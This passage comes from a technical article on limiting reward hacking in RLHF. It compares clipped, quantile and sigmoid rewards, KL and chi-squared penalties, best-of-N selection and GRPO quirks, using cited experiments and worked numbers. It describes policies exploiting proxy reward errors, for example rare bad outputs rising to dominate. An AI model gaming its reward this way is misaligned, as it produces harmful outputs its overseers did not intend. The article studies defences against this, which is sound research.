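A reward that keeps some slope at the top loses less mean reward, but it sets a looser cap on how much more likely training can make any output. Best-of-118 sampling, which is the optimum for the logarithm of the quantile at β = 1/117, also has a KL divergence of 3.78 nats. Its mean reward is 2.57, a loss of 7%, and its cap is 118.

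These losses are all in proxy reward. Whether quality also falls depends on how much it rises with score at the high end. Suppose true quality equals the score up to 2, and each further point of score adds only s points of quality. The clipped policy's average quality is then 2 + 0.37s. The raw tilt's is 1.87 + 0.88s, because 23% of its responses score below 2 while many others score well above it. The two are equal at s = 0.26, so in this example clipping lowers quality only if a point of score above 2 adds more than about a quarter as much quality as a point below it.

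### Flatten the top or repair it?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that developers should make the reward more accurate at the top. Their theorem uses the setting of the quantile reward. The true reward of the reference policy's responses is uniform between 0 and 1, and the proxy rearranges it: a response with true reward x gets the proxy score f(x), and the proxy scores are also uniform. The KL divergence of the optimal policy then depends only on β, because every rearrangement leaves the distribution of proxy scores unchanged. The average true reward, which here equals the win rate against the reference policy, is

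∫₀¹ f⁻¹(u)·exp(u/β) du / (β(exp(1/β) − 1)).

The term f⁻¹(u) is the true quality of a response with proxy score u, and its weight grows exponentially with u. At β = 0.1, the top tenth of proxy scores accounts for 63% of the weight and the bottom half for less than 1%.

Zhang and colleagues plotted the win rate against the KL divergence for several kinds of proxy error. When the proxy reversed the order of the best responses, the win rate looked acceptable at small divergences and collapsed at larger ones. When the proxy ordered the top 10% correctly and reversed the rest, the win rate approached the optimum at moderate divergences. The formula gives the following win rates for these two errors and for a third, in which the proxy moves the worst 1% of responses to the top and leaves the rest in order.

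| β | KL, in nats | All correct | Top 10% reversed | Top half reversed | Only top 10% correct | Worst 1% moved to the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 81% | 80% | 63% | 49% | 77% |
| 0.1 | 1.30 | 90% | 89% | 60% | 64% | 81% |
| 0.01 | 3.61 | 99% | 91% | 51% | 99% | 37% |

The collapse is deeper when the misplaced responses are worse. Reversing the order of the top 10% loses at most ten percentage points, since even the worst of those responses is better than 90% of the reference policy's responses. Moving a small number of terrible responses to the top does far more damage, and a density-ratio cap guards against this.

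In the same setting, flattening the top of the reward lowers the win rate by about one point when the proxy ranks responses correctly and raises it by twelve when the proxy ranks the worst 1% first. A policy that samples evenly from the top 10% of proxy scores has a KL divergence of 2.30 nats, and the quantile reward reaches that divergence at β = 0.037. If the proxy is right, the quantile reward wins 96% of comparisons and the flat policy wins 95%. If the proxy reverses the order of the top 10%, they win 93% and 95%. If it ranks the worst 1% first, they win 74% and 86%.

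Zhang and colleagues used rubric-based rewards to repair the ranking. The model in training rarely produces very good responses, so they took examples from stronger models. GPT-4.1 wrote an initial rubric for each prompt, then compared the two highest-scoring examples and added criteria that distinguished them. It repeated this with new pairs. In one medical case, two strong answers tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion requiring the answer to mention urgent imaging.

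They trained Qwen3-8B-Base with each version of the rubrics and compared its answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger model from the same family. On health prompts, the win rate was 21.7% with the initial rubrics, 22.4% after one refinement with a pair of good responses, 26.5% after one with a pair of excellent responses, and 34.4% after four refinements with varied excellent responses. On finance prompts, it rose from 37.2% with the initial rubrics to 49.6% with the final ones. In longer runs, models trained on the initial rubrics peaked early and then declined. The refined rubrics delayed this decline but didn't prevent it. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the comparisons. This was deliberate, to remove any mismatch between the rubric writer's preferences and the judge's, but it means the win rates don't show how much people would prefer the answers.

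Even after refinement, the rubrics ranked strong responses poorly. The initial rubrics picked the judge's preferred response in 40.3% of pairs from the stronger model, compared with 66.2% of pairs from the weaker one. Refinement raised the first figure to between 42% and 49%. Accuracy can fall below 50%, the rate expected from guessing, because Zhang and colleagues counted ties as errors, and rubrics often give two strong answers the same score. An unrefined rubric's reward is therefore already partly flat across strong responses, and refinement helps it distinguish between them.

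The log-sigmoid reward flattens the reward for the best responses because its inventors doubted that a reward model can rank them reliably. Two of them later worked on *Chasing the Tail*, which also assumes that errors among the highest scores cause most of the harm after training. The two approaches differ on whether a developer can get reliable information about those responses at a reasonable cost. Zhang and colleagues report that 5,000 extra responses from stronger models didn't help an ordinary reward model guide the policy, while others have succeeded with up to 20 million samples. Flattening is the safer choice with an ordinary reward model and a modest budget, but a developer with good rubrics can set the ceiling higher and keep more of the ranking below it.

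Better accuracy doesn't remove the need for the cap, since a response that the reference policy gives once in a million tries might still get the highest score.

Clipping also appears in theoretical work on users who disagree. A single reward model can't represent everyone's preferences, so training may serve the average user badly. Researchers measure this by distortion, the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility under the trained policy. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) showed that the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with b, the Bradley–Terry parameter that scales differences in utility before they enter the sigmoid.

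In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues analyse RLHF with clipped rewards. They trace the exponential growth to a mismatch between the reference policy and the distribution that generates the responses people compare. Let B be an upper bound on the logarithm of the density ratio between the two. In what they call a representative regime of KL regularization, the distortion is of order b·B, up to logarithmic factors. With b = 10 and densities within a factor of 100 of each other, b·B is about 46, while exp(b) is about 22,000. When the two distributions match, the distortion is of order b, which is the best possible up to a constant. They conclude that a mismatch makes some loss unavoidable, but that the loss stays moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

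So RLHF with clipped rewards can serve a varied population reasonably well, especially if people compare responses from the reference policy. But these results hold only up to constant factors, so they are far too coarse to detect a 14% loss. They also concern average utility, not rare harms.

### Why flat rewards slow learning

Policy-gradient methods such as PPO and GRPO sample responses and make the better ones more likely. The gradient of the average reward is

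∇E_π[r(y)] = E_π[(r(y) − μ)·∇log π(y)],

where μ is the policy's current mean reward. If every likely response earns nearly the same reward, r(y) − μ is close to zero throughout and so is the gradient. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the gradient's length is at most the standard deviation of the reward multiplied by the root-mean-square length of ∇log π(y). A transformation that halves the spread of rewards among the current policy's responses halves this limit.

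Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a gradient that starts small can't grow fast enough to compensate. For a language model trained with exact gradients and very small steps, the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the initial variance of the reward within a prompt, averaged over prompts. Shrinking all reward differences a thousandfold divides V by a million and raises this lower bound a hundredfold. For a simplified policy with one trainable number per response, the lower bound rises a thousandfold.

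The bound applies to the true reward as well as the proxy, and it doesn't depend on ranking accuracy. Training can therefore be arbitrarily slow even with a reward model that orders every pair of responses correctly. Razin and colleagues also construct the opposite case, in which the reward model gets nearly every comparison wrong but gives one good response a much higher score than the rest. The simplified policy then improves in time proportional to 1/p, where p is the initial probability of that response.

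They tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with a strong reward model called ArmoRM standing in for the true reward. They trained five proxy reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from other models. A sixth reward had perfect accuracy but low variance. They put all six rewards on the same overall scale and trained the policy with each one in three separate runs of six epochs, using a KL coefficient of 0.05.

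| Reward | Variance within a prompt | Accuracy on the policy's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy trained only on the policy's own responses | 0.630 | 66% |
| Proxy trained only on other models' responses | 0.314 | 59% |
| ArmoRM, the stand-in for the true reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| Perfectly accurate, low variance | 0.111 | 100% |

Training on the perfectly accurate reward with low variance raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training on less accurate proxies. For the first couple of epochs, training on one proxy worked better than training on the true reward. The proxies' advantage disappeared with longer training, because the true reward levelled off sooner under them and sometimes fell. Training on accurate rewards reached a given level of true reward with less KL divergence.

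Razin and colleagues made the low-variance reward by multiplying the true reward by 0.001 on half of the training prompts, which left almost no signal on those prompts and didn't change the others. An uncentered sigmoid that saturates on half of the prompts would have much the same effect. The experiment is therefore better evidence about losing the signal on some prompts than about gently flattening the highest rewards on every prompt.

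The size of the effect is also uncertain. Across the six reward models, the correlation between initial variance and the rise in true reward after one epoch was 0.83. In three variants of the experiment with a smaller Pythia model, it was 0.41, 0.26 and 0.39. Variance predicted the rise in the proxy reward more reliably, with correlations between 0.66 and 0.98. This is expected because high variance speeds up learning whether the reward is right or wrong.

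### Where the curve should be steep

The variance of the transformed rewards depends on the policy as well as the reward, so the policy can learn quickly at first and slowly later. For example, if the scores have a standard deviation of 2 and their centered mean is 0 at the start of training, PAR (the centered sigmoid) produces rewards with a standard deviation of 0.31. If training raises the mean to 6 without changing the spread of the scores, the standard deviation of the transformed rewards falls to 0.04.

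Fu and colleagues recommend a reward that rises rapidly at first and then saturates, because they found low scores safer to optimize than high ones. Centering places a typical response from the starting model at zero, where the sigmoid is steepest. PAR's win rate barely changed when they varied the number of reference responses from one to ten, but the uncentered sigmoid did much worse than PAR did with a single reference.

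This is unsurprising given the slopes. If a prompt's raw scores are near 5, the uncentered sigmoid has a slope of 0.007, against 0.25 for the centered one. The same difference in scores then gives the policy a training signal about 38 times weaker, while the KL penalty is unchanged. Slower learning and a heavier effective penalty would both lower the win rate, and the comparison can't separate their effects.

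The right-shifted sigmoid σ(3(x − 3)) has the opposite shape, with a slow start and a steep middle. At a centered score of 0 its slope is 0.0004, nearly 700 times smaller than PAR's. At a score of 3 it is 0.75, about 17 times larger than PAR's. Win rates were low early in training, and hacking followed once the policy reached the steep part. The upper bound didn't prevent this, because the incentive to raise the score was strongest just before the curve saturated. Fu and colleagues leave open how quickly the ideal curve should rise and flatten.

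A policy that starts far below the reference score gets a strong signal from the log-sigmoid, whose slope approaches 1 there, but almost none from PAR.

### Groups in which every response ties

If all the rewards in a GRPO group are equal, every response's advantage is zero and the group teaches nothing. For a right-or-wrong grader and a pass rate p, Bay and Yearick give the probability of such a silent group as

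p^G + (1 − p)^G,

where G is the group size. With eight responses per group, this is under 1% at a pass rate of 50%, 43% at 90%, and 92% at 99%. On Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded pass rates, they put the silent share at 44% for groups of eight.

The share tends to grow as training succeeds. *PAPO* (2026) reports that it rose from about 40% to 69% while Qwen2.5-7B trained on right-or-wrong rewards, and that accuracy levelled off at the same time. The grader also gave a lucky guess the same reward as a rigorous derivation, so the model had no incentive to reason better once its answers were correct.

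Clipping creates the same ties on a continuous reward. In the clipped normal example at β = 0.1, the optimal policy reaches the ceiling 77% of the time, so 12% of groups of eight would tie completely. If it reached the ceiling 99% of the time, 92% of groups would. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards groups that tie completely and samples replacements. If 69% of groups tied, it would have to generate more than three groups for each one it used.

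These ties waste computation, but not all of them reduce quality. When every response in a group is at the ceiling, the clipped reward provides no further signal. If the loss includes a KL term, only that term still acts, pulling the policy back toward the reference. This keeps the responses at the ceiling close to their original proportions, as the cap requires. When every response in a group fails, the tie does sacrifice quality, because the policy still has something to learn on that prompt.

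### Small differences, magnified

A sigmoid rarely produces exact ties, and this causes a different problem when GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four responses have centered scores of 5, 5.5, 6 and 6.5. The sigmoid turns these into rewards between 0.9933 and 0.9985, which shrinks the gap between the best and worst almost 300-fold, but dividing by the standard deviation restores most of the gap.

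| Centered score | Sigmoid reward | Standardized raw score | Standardized sigmoid reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9933 | −1.34 | −1.53 |
| 5.5 | 0.9959 | −0.45 | −0.20 |
| 6 | 0.9975 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| 6.5 | 0.9985 | 1.34 | 1.11 |

The best response's advantage falls only from 1.34 to 1.11, so the saturation meant to limit optimization toward high scores has almost no effect. In large groups, dividing by a standard deviation s has the same effect as using a penalty coefficient of βs. Here s is 0.002, so a nominal β of 0.005 would become about 0.00001.

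*Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes this as an "illusory advantage" in image-generation models. Reward models often give similar images nearly identical scores. GRPO divides differences in score by the group's standard deviation, so tiny differences, including those caused by the reward model's errors, drive large updates. Scores kept rising while the images became oversaturated with one reward model and unnaturally dark with another.

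Wang and colleagues' remedy is to compare every pair of images in a group and use each image's win rate as its reward. Win rates lie between 0 and 1 and are usually well spread out, so dividing by the standard deviation magnifies their differences less. But a win rate can turn a negligible difference into a large one, since the slightly better of two near-identical images gets the full win. The method helps only if direct comparisons are more reliable than differences between scores, which they argue is true for similar images. It also ranks responses against the current policy, which gives a far weaker cap than ranking them against the reference.

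Adding a small extra term to a saturated reward can be worse still. Suppose a developer clips the reward and subtracts a length penalty of at most 0.001. In a group where every response reaches the ceiling, only the length penalty varies, and standardizing cancels the factor of 0.001. The policy then trains on length alone, at full strength. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) proves a similar result for agents whose attempts at a task all fail, where a small added reward becomes the entire signal and can make training collapse. Discarding the groups in which every attempt fails can prevent this, but only if the filter is applied to the task reward alone. *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* (2026) examines implementations of DAPO in which the filter can use the combined reward. The filter may then keep a group that failed entirely, because the extra term gives it some variance.

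Saturation has the opposite effect when a developer adds several rewards without standardizing each one first. *MO-GRPO* (2025) finds that GRPO tends to optimize the rewards with the highest variance and give the others little weight. In one translation task, the model's readability improved, but its consistency with the source text did not. If a helpfulness reward has a standard deviation of 1 within a group and an independent, saturated safety reward has one of 0.04, the safety reward accounts for less than 0.2% of the variance of the sum. *MO-GRPO* standardizes each reward separately, which keeps the safety reward from being drowned out but also magnifies the small differences that saturation shrank.

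The variant Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which preserves the shape of the transformed reward but also brings back the small gradients. A developer who wants the cap has to accept slower learning near the ceiling, because larger gradients there would push the policy toward the scores that the transformation was meant to make unimportant.

### An easier target for the value function

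Bounded rewards make learning easier for PPO's value function, or critic, whose loss is the squared error of its predictions. With raw scores, one prediction that is off by 10 adds as much to the loss as 10,000 predictions that are each off by 0.1. If the final reward and the predictions are all between 0 and 1, the reward can't cause an error larger than 1. The return also includes the KL penalties, which the bound doesn't cover, but at β = 0.005 a log-ratio of 20 nats adds only 0.1.

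The critic's target also moves less as the policy improves. In the example where the mean score rises from 0 to 6, the average raw reward moves by three times its initial standard deviation. The average PAR reward moves from 0.5 to 0.99, which is about one and a half times its initial standard deviation. Both effects fit the steadier critic loss that Fu and colleagues observed with PAR. GRPO trains no critic, so its users get the drawbacks of saturation without this benefit.

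Saturation also gives developers a signal for when to stop training. In Fu and colleagues' PAR runs, the training reward levelled off while the win rate was still high, so a developer could stop at that plateau without repeatedly running outside evaluations. A raw reward that keeps rising during hacking doesn't provide this signal.

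## Can the same limit be had without changing the reward?

Clipping, saturating and ranking all limit harm by discarding differences between scores. A developer can instead keep the scores and change the penalty, or skip reward training and choose among responses that the reference policy generates.

### A penalty on the ratio itself

The KL penalty charges only for the logarithm of the density ratio. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, add a term that charges for the ratio itself. Write z for a response's density ratio. The added term is the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which they define as half the reference average of (z − 1)². The objective becomes

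J(π) = E_π[r(y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref) − β·χ²(π‖π_ref).

At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another can't raise the objective, so its derivative with respect to z equals the same constant λ for every response. This gives

z + log z = (r − λ)/β.

The cap follows from the fact that z averages one under the reference policy. The response with the lowest reward has the smallest z, which can't exceed one, so z + log z is at most 1 there. Going from the lowest reward to the highest adds at most R/β. The largest z is at least one, so its logarithm isn't negative, and

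z ≤ 1 + R/β.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues state this bound only up to a constant factor, which is one by the argument above. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.005, the cap is 201, compared with e²⁰⁰ under KL alone.

Their main example compares KL alone with the combined penalty on a single rare mistake. A safe answer has a base rate of one half and scores 0.5. A bad answer has a base rate of one in a million, but the reward model wrongly gives it a score of 1. KL alone gives the bad answer at least about half of the probability at any β below 0.038. The combined penalty keeps it below 28 in a million at β = 0.038.

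The cap still requires a bounded reward, but when the reward is unbounded, the combined penalty limits z more than KL alone does. Averaging the optimality condition over the reference policy gives (μ − λ)/β ≤ 1, where μ is the mean reward, because log z averages at most zero. Every response that scores above the mean therefore has z ≤ 1 + (r − μ)/β, a bound that grows linearly with the reward, whereas z grows exponentially under KL alone. In the standard normal example at β = 0.2, the probability of a score above 5 stays below 8 in a million, compared with one half under KL alone.

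An optimum also exists for heavy-tailed rewards with finite variance. One example is Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has no optimum under KL alone. If the harmful outputs are those with the top millionth of rewards, their total probability at the optimum stays below 0.08% when β = 0.2.

### The same β is not the same penalty

These comparisons make the combined penalty look better than it is, because at equal β it also holds back good responses. Suppose a grader gives 0 or 1 and the reference policy passes once in a thousand tries. Raising the pass rate to one half requires β = 0.145 with KL alone and β = 0.002 with the combined penalty. Both give the same policy, because all passing responses have the same reward. If the developer then uses those values on every prompt, the range bounds are 999 and about 500 respectively, which differ by only a factor of two.

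The χ² term helps more when rewards are graded. With the χ² penalty alone, the optimal z is (r − λ)/β where that is positive, and zero elsewhere. In the standard normal example, KL alone (at β = 0.364) and χ² alone (at β = 0.0067) both reach a mean reward of 2.75, but responses that score above 5 make up 1.2% of the output with KL and 0.013% with χ².

The combined penalty also preserves more of the limit when training falls short of the optimum. If a policy's value is ε below the best possible, the average of (z − z*)² under the reference is at most 2ε/β, where z* is the optimal ratio. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the policy's rate of a harm with base rate p is then within √(2εp/β) of the optimal policy's rate. At β = 0.005 and a shortfall of 0.01, the rate of a harm with a base rate of one in a million stays below about 0.22%. Under KL alone, the same shortfall could raise a harm's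 rate from 0.001% at the optimum to 22%.

However, z is hard to work with for long texts. If each token of a 500-token response becomes 5% more likely, the response's ratio is about 4×10¹⁰. A few such responses can dominate an estimate of the penalty and make it much larger than the reward.

### What χPO did in practice

Huang, Zhan and colleagues built the combined penalty into χPO, a small change to DPO. χPO replaces DPO's log-ratio, log z, with z + log z when comparing a preferred and a rejected response. It also clips the scaled difference between the two values, which removes the incentive to widen the gap past a set point but doesn't stop it from widening. Their theory assumes that the gap is bounded.

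The experiment used a Pythia model with a billion parameters, trained to summarize Reddit posts with three random seeds. GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

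The best results of the two methods don't differ significantly, but χPO tolerates a small β and extra training much better. Some of this advantage comes from using the same β for both, and the χPO model stayed much closer to the reference in KL divergence. The experiment didn't measure rare harms.

### Choosing among the reference policy's responses

Best-of-N sampling caps the probability of returning any given response, whatever the reward. It can return a response only if that response appears among the N draws. Each draw produces response y with probability π_ref(y), so y appears with probability at most N·π_ref(y).

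The density ratio is therefore at most N. The proof does not depend on the reward, so the cap holds for heavy-tailed scores, adversarial strings, and any other rule for choosing among the draws. It also applies to the deployed system, because there is no training run that might stop short of its optimum.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact distribution of best-of-N responses when no two responses tie. The probability of returning y is F(y)^N − F₋(y)^N, where F(y) is the chance that one draw scores no higher than y and F₋(y) is the chance that it scores strictly lower. If a harm has base rate p and outranks everything else, its probability is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With N = 200, that probability is almost the same as under the quantile reward at β = 0.005.

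Many papers state that the KL divergence of best-of-N from the reference is exactly

log N − (N − 1)/N,

which is 4.3 nats for N = 200. Beirami and colleagues prove that this is only an upper bound. If the reference policy chooses between two equally likely responses, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, however large N is. The formula is accurate when every single response is improbable and N isn't too large. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives similar bounds for the Rényi divergences, and as the order rises they approach log N, the logarithm of the cap.

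Best-of-N can still lower quality, because a large N gives the reward model more chances to pick a response it overrates. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) tested this on school mathematics problems with the small model Phi-3-Mini. Choosing the best of 8,192 responses with a weak reward model lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the reference policy, while a stronger reward model raised it by 13.1%.

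Huang, Block and colleagues propose sampling from the optimum of the χ² penalty instead. Their method estimates λ from a batch of responses, then draws responses one at a time and accepts each with probability proportional to z. The expected number of draws is about the largest density ratio, so the cap on that ratio also determines how much computation is needed. At β = 0.005, that is around 200 draws with the χ² penalty and e²⁰⁰ with KL. The method raised accuracy by 0.9% with the weak reward model and 12.4% with the stronger one. The comparison with best-of-N somewhat favours their method, because they tuned its β but held N at 8,192.

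*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) proves that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is close to the best possible method when the goal is to win comparisons against the reference policy. To keep a larger N from making reward hacking worse, Sriraman and Block sample N responses and return a random one from the N/M with the highest reward. No response can then be more than M times as likely as it was under the reference policy, however many responses the developer samples.

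In the limit of many draws, this is the quantilizer with q = 1/M. Sriraman and Block also derive it from a penalty that applies only to the part of the density ratio above M, with a coefficient equal to the maximum reward. For M = 200, the quantilizer's win rate on the proxy reward is 99.75%, compared with 99.5% for best-of-200, which has the same cap on the density ratio.

All these methods require extra generation for every answer to impose the cap. One variant selects the best of several continuations after each block of text. Beirami and colleagues report that it generally reaches a similar balance of reward and KL divergence with a tenth as many samples. However, the caps multiply across blocks, so choosing the best of 10 continuations for each of 20 blocks gives an overall cap of 10²⁰.

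### Changes that remove the cap

Some newer penalties weaken the limit on purpose, to let the model explore. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-RFT*, measure the KL divergence from a mixture of the current policy and the reference, απ + (1 − α)π_ref, instead of from the reference alone. The charge for a token with density ratio z is

log(z/(αz + 1 − α)),

which never exceeds log(1/α), or 0.22 at their α of 0.8. This caps the penalty, not the density ratio. Take the earlier example with β = 0.1, where only a one-in-a-million harmful response earns a reward of 1, and treat the response as a single choice. The ordinary penalty keeps it at 2.2%. With the skewed penalty, always giving that response costs only 0.022, so the optimal policy gives it at least 97.7% of the time.

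The skewed penalty is still large when training makes a response much less likely, so it may protect common good behaviours. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics with GRPO and tested its factual accuracy on TruthfulQA.

| Penalty | MATH, within four attempts | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.0% | 48.9% |
| None | 61.0% | 35.0% |
| Ordinary KL | 51.0% | 48.0% |
| Skewed KL | 60.0% | 46.5% |

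The skewed penalty kept most of both benefits. The experiment used β = 0.04 for both penalties, so it does not show whether ordinary KL with a smaller β would do as well.

Tempering the reference can also remove the cap. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, raise the reference probabilities to a power t before tilting them. In the notation used here, the optimum is proportional to π_ref(y)^t·exp(r(y)/β), and the density ratio is proportional to

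π_ref(y)^(t−1)·exp(r(y)/β).

If t is below one, the first factor grows without limit as π_ref(y) approaches zero, even when the reward is bounded. Suppose nonsense makes up a millionth of the reference policy's output but is spread evenly over a million times as many strings as its sensible answers. With t = 0.5 and no reward, nonsense rises to half of the output. A power t above one makes improbable responses rarer, but it also favours short answers, because every extra token lowers a response's probability.

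Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino choose t and the weight on the reward using 200 examples with known answers. On multiple-choice questions, the best t was close to zero when the proxy was accurate, which almost removes the reference policy. Removing it is harmless with five possible answers but could be dangerous with free text. Their method for free text is safer than its target distribution, because it selects from at most 200 responses drawn from one reference model. By the best-of-N argument, its density ratio relative to that model is therefore at most 200 for any t.

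The final table compares these routes with two of the reward transformations. The caps for penalties and rewards apply to exact optima, while the caps for selection apply to the responses actually returned.

| Route | Cap on the density ratio | Requirement on the reward | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty alone | exp(R/β) | bounded | cap is too large at usual β |
| KL plus χ² penalty | 1 + R/β | bounded | penalty is hard to estimate for long responses |
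| Best-of-N | N | none | N responses for every answer |
| Random choice from the top N/M of N draws | M | none | N responses for every answer; ignores ranking within the top group |
| Skewed KL penalty | none useful | a bound doesn't help | rare responses can take over |
| Tempered reference, power below one | none in general | a bound doesn't help | favours improbable text |
| Clipping at the top fraction q | 1/q | none | reference samples for each prompt; no signal above the threshold |
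| Quantile reward | about 1/β | none | reference samples for each prompt; ignores the size of score differences |
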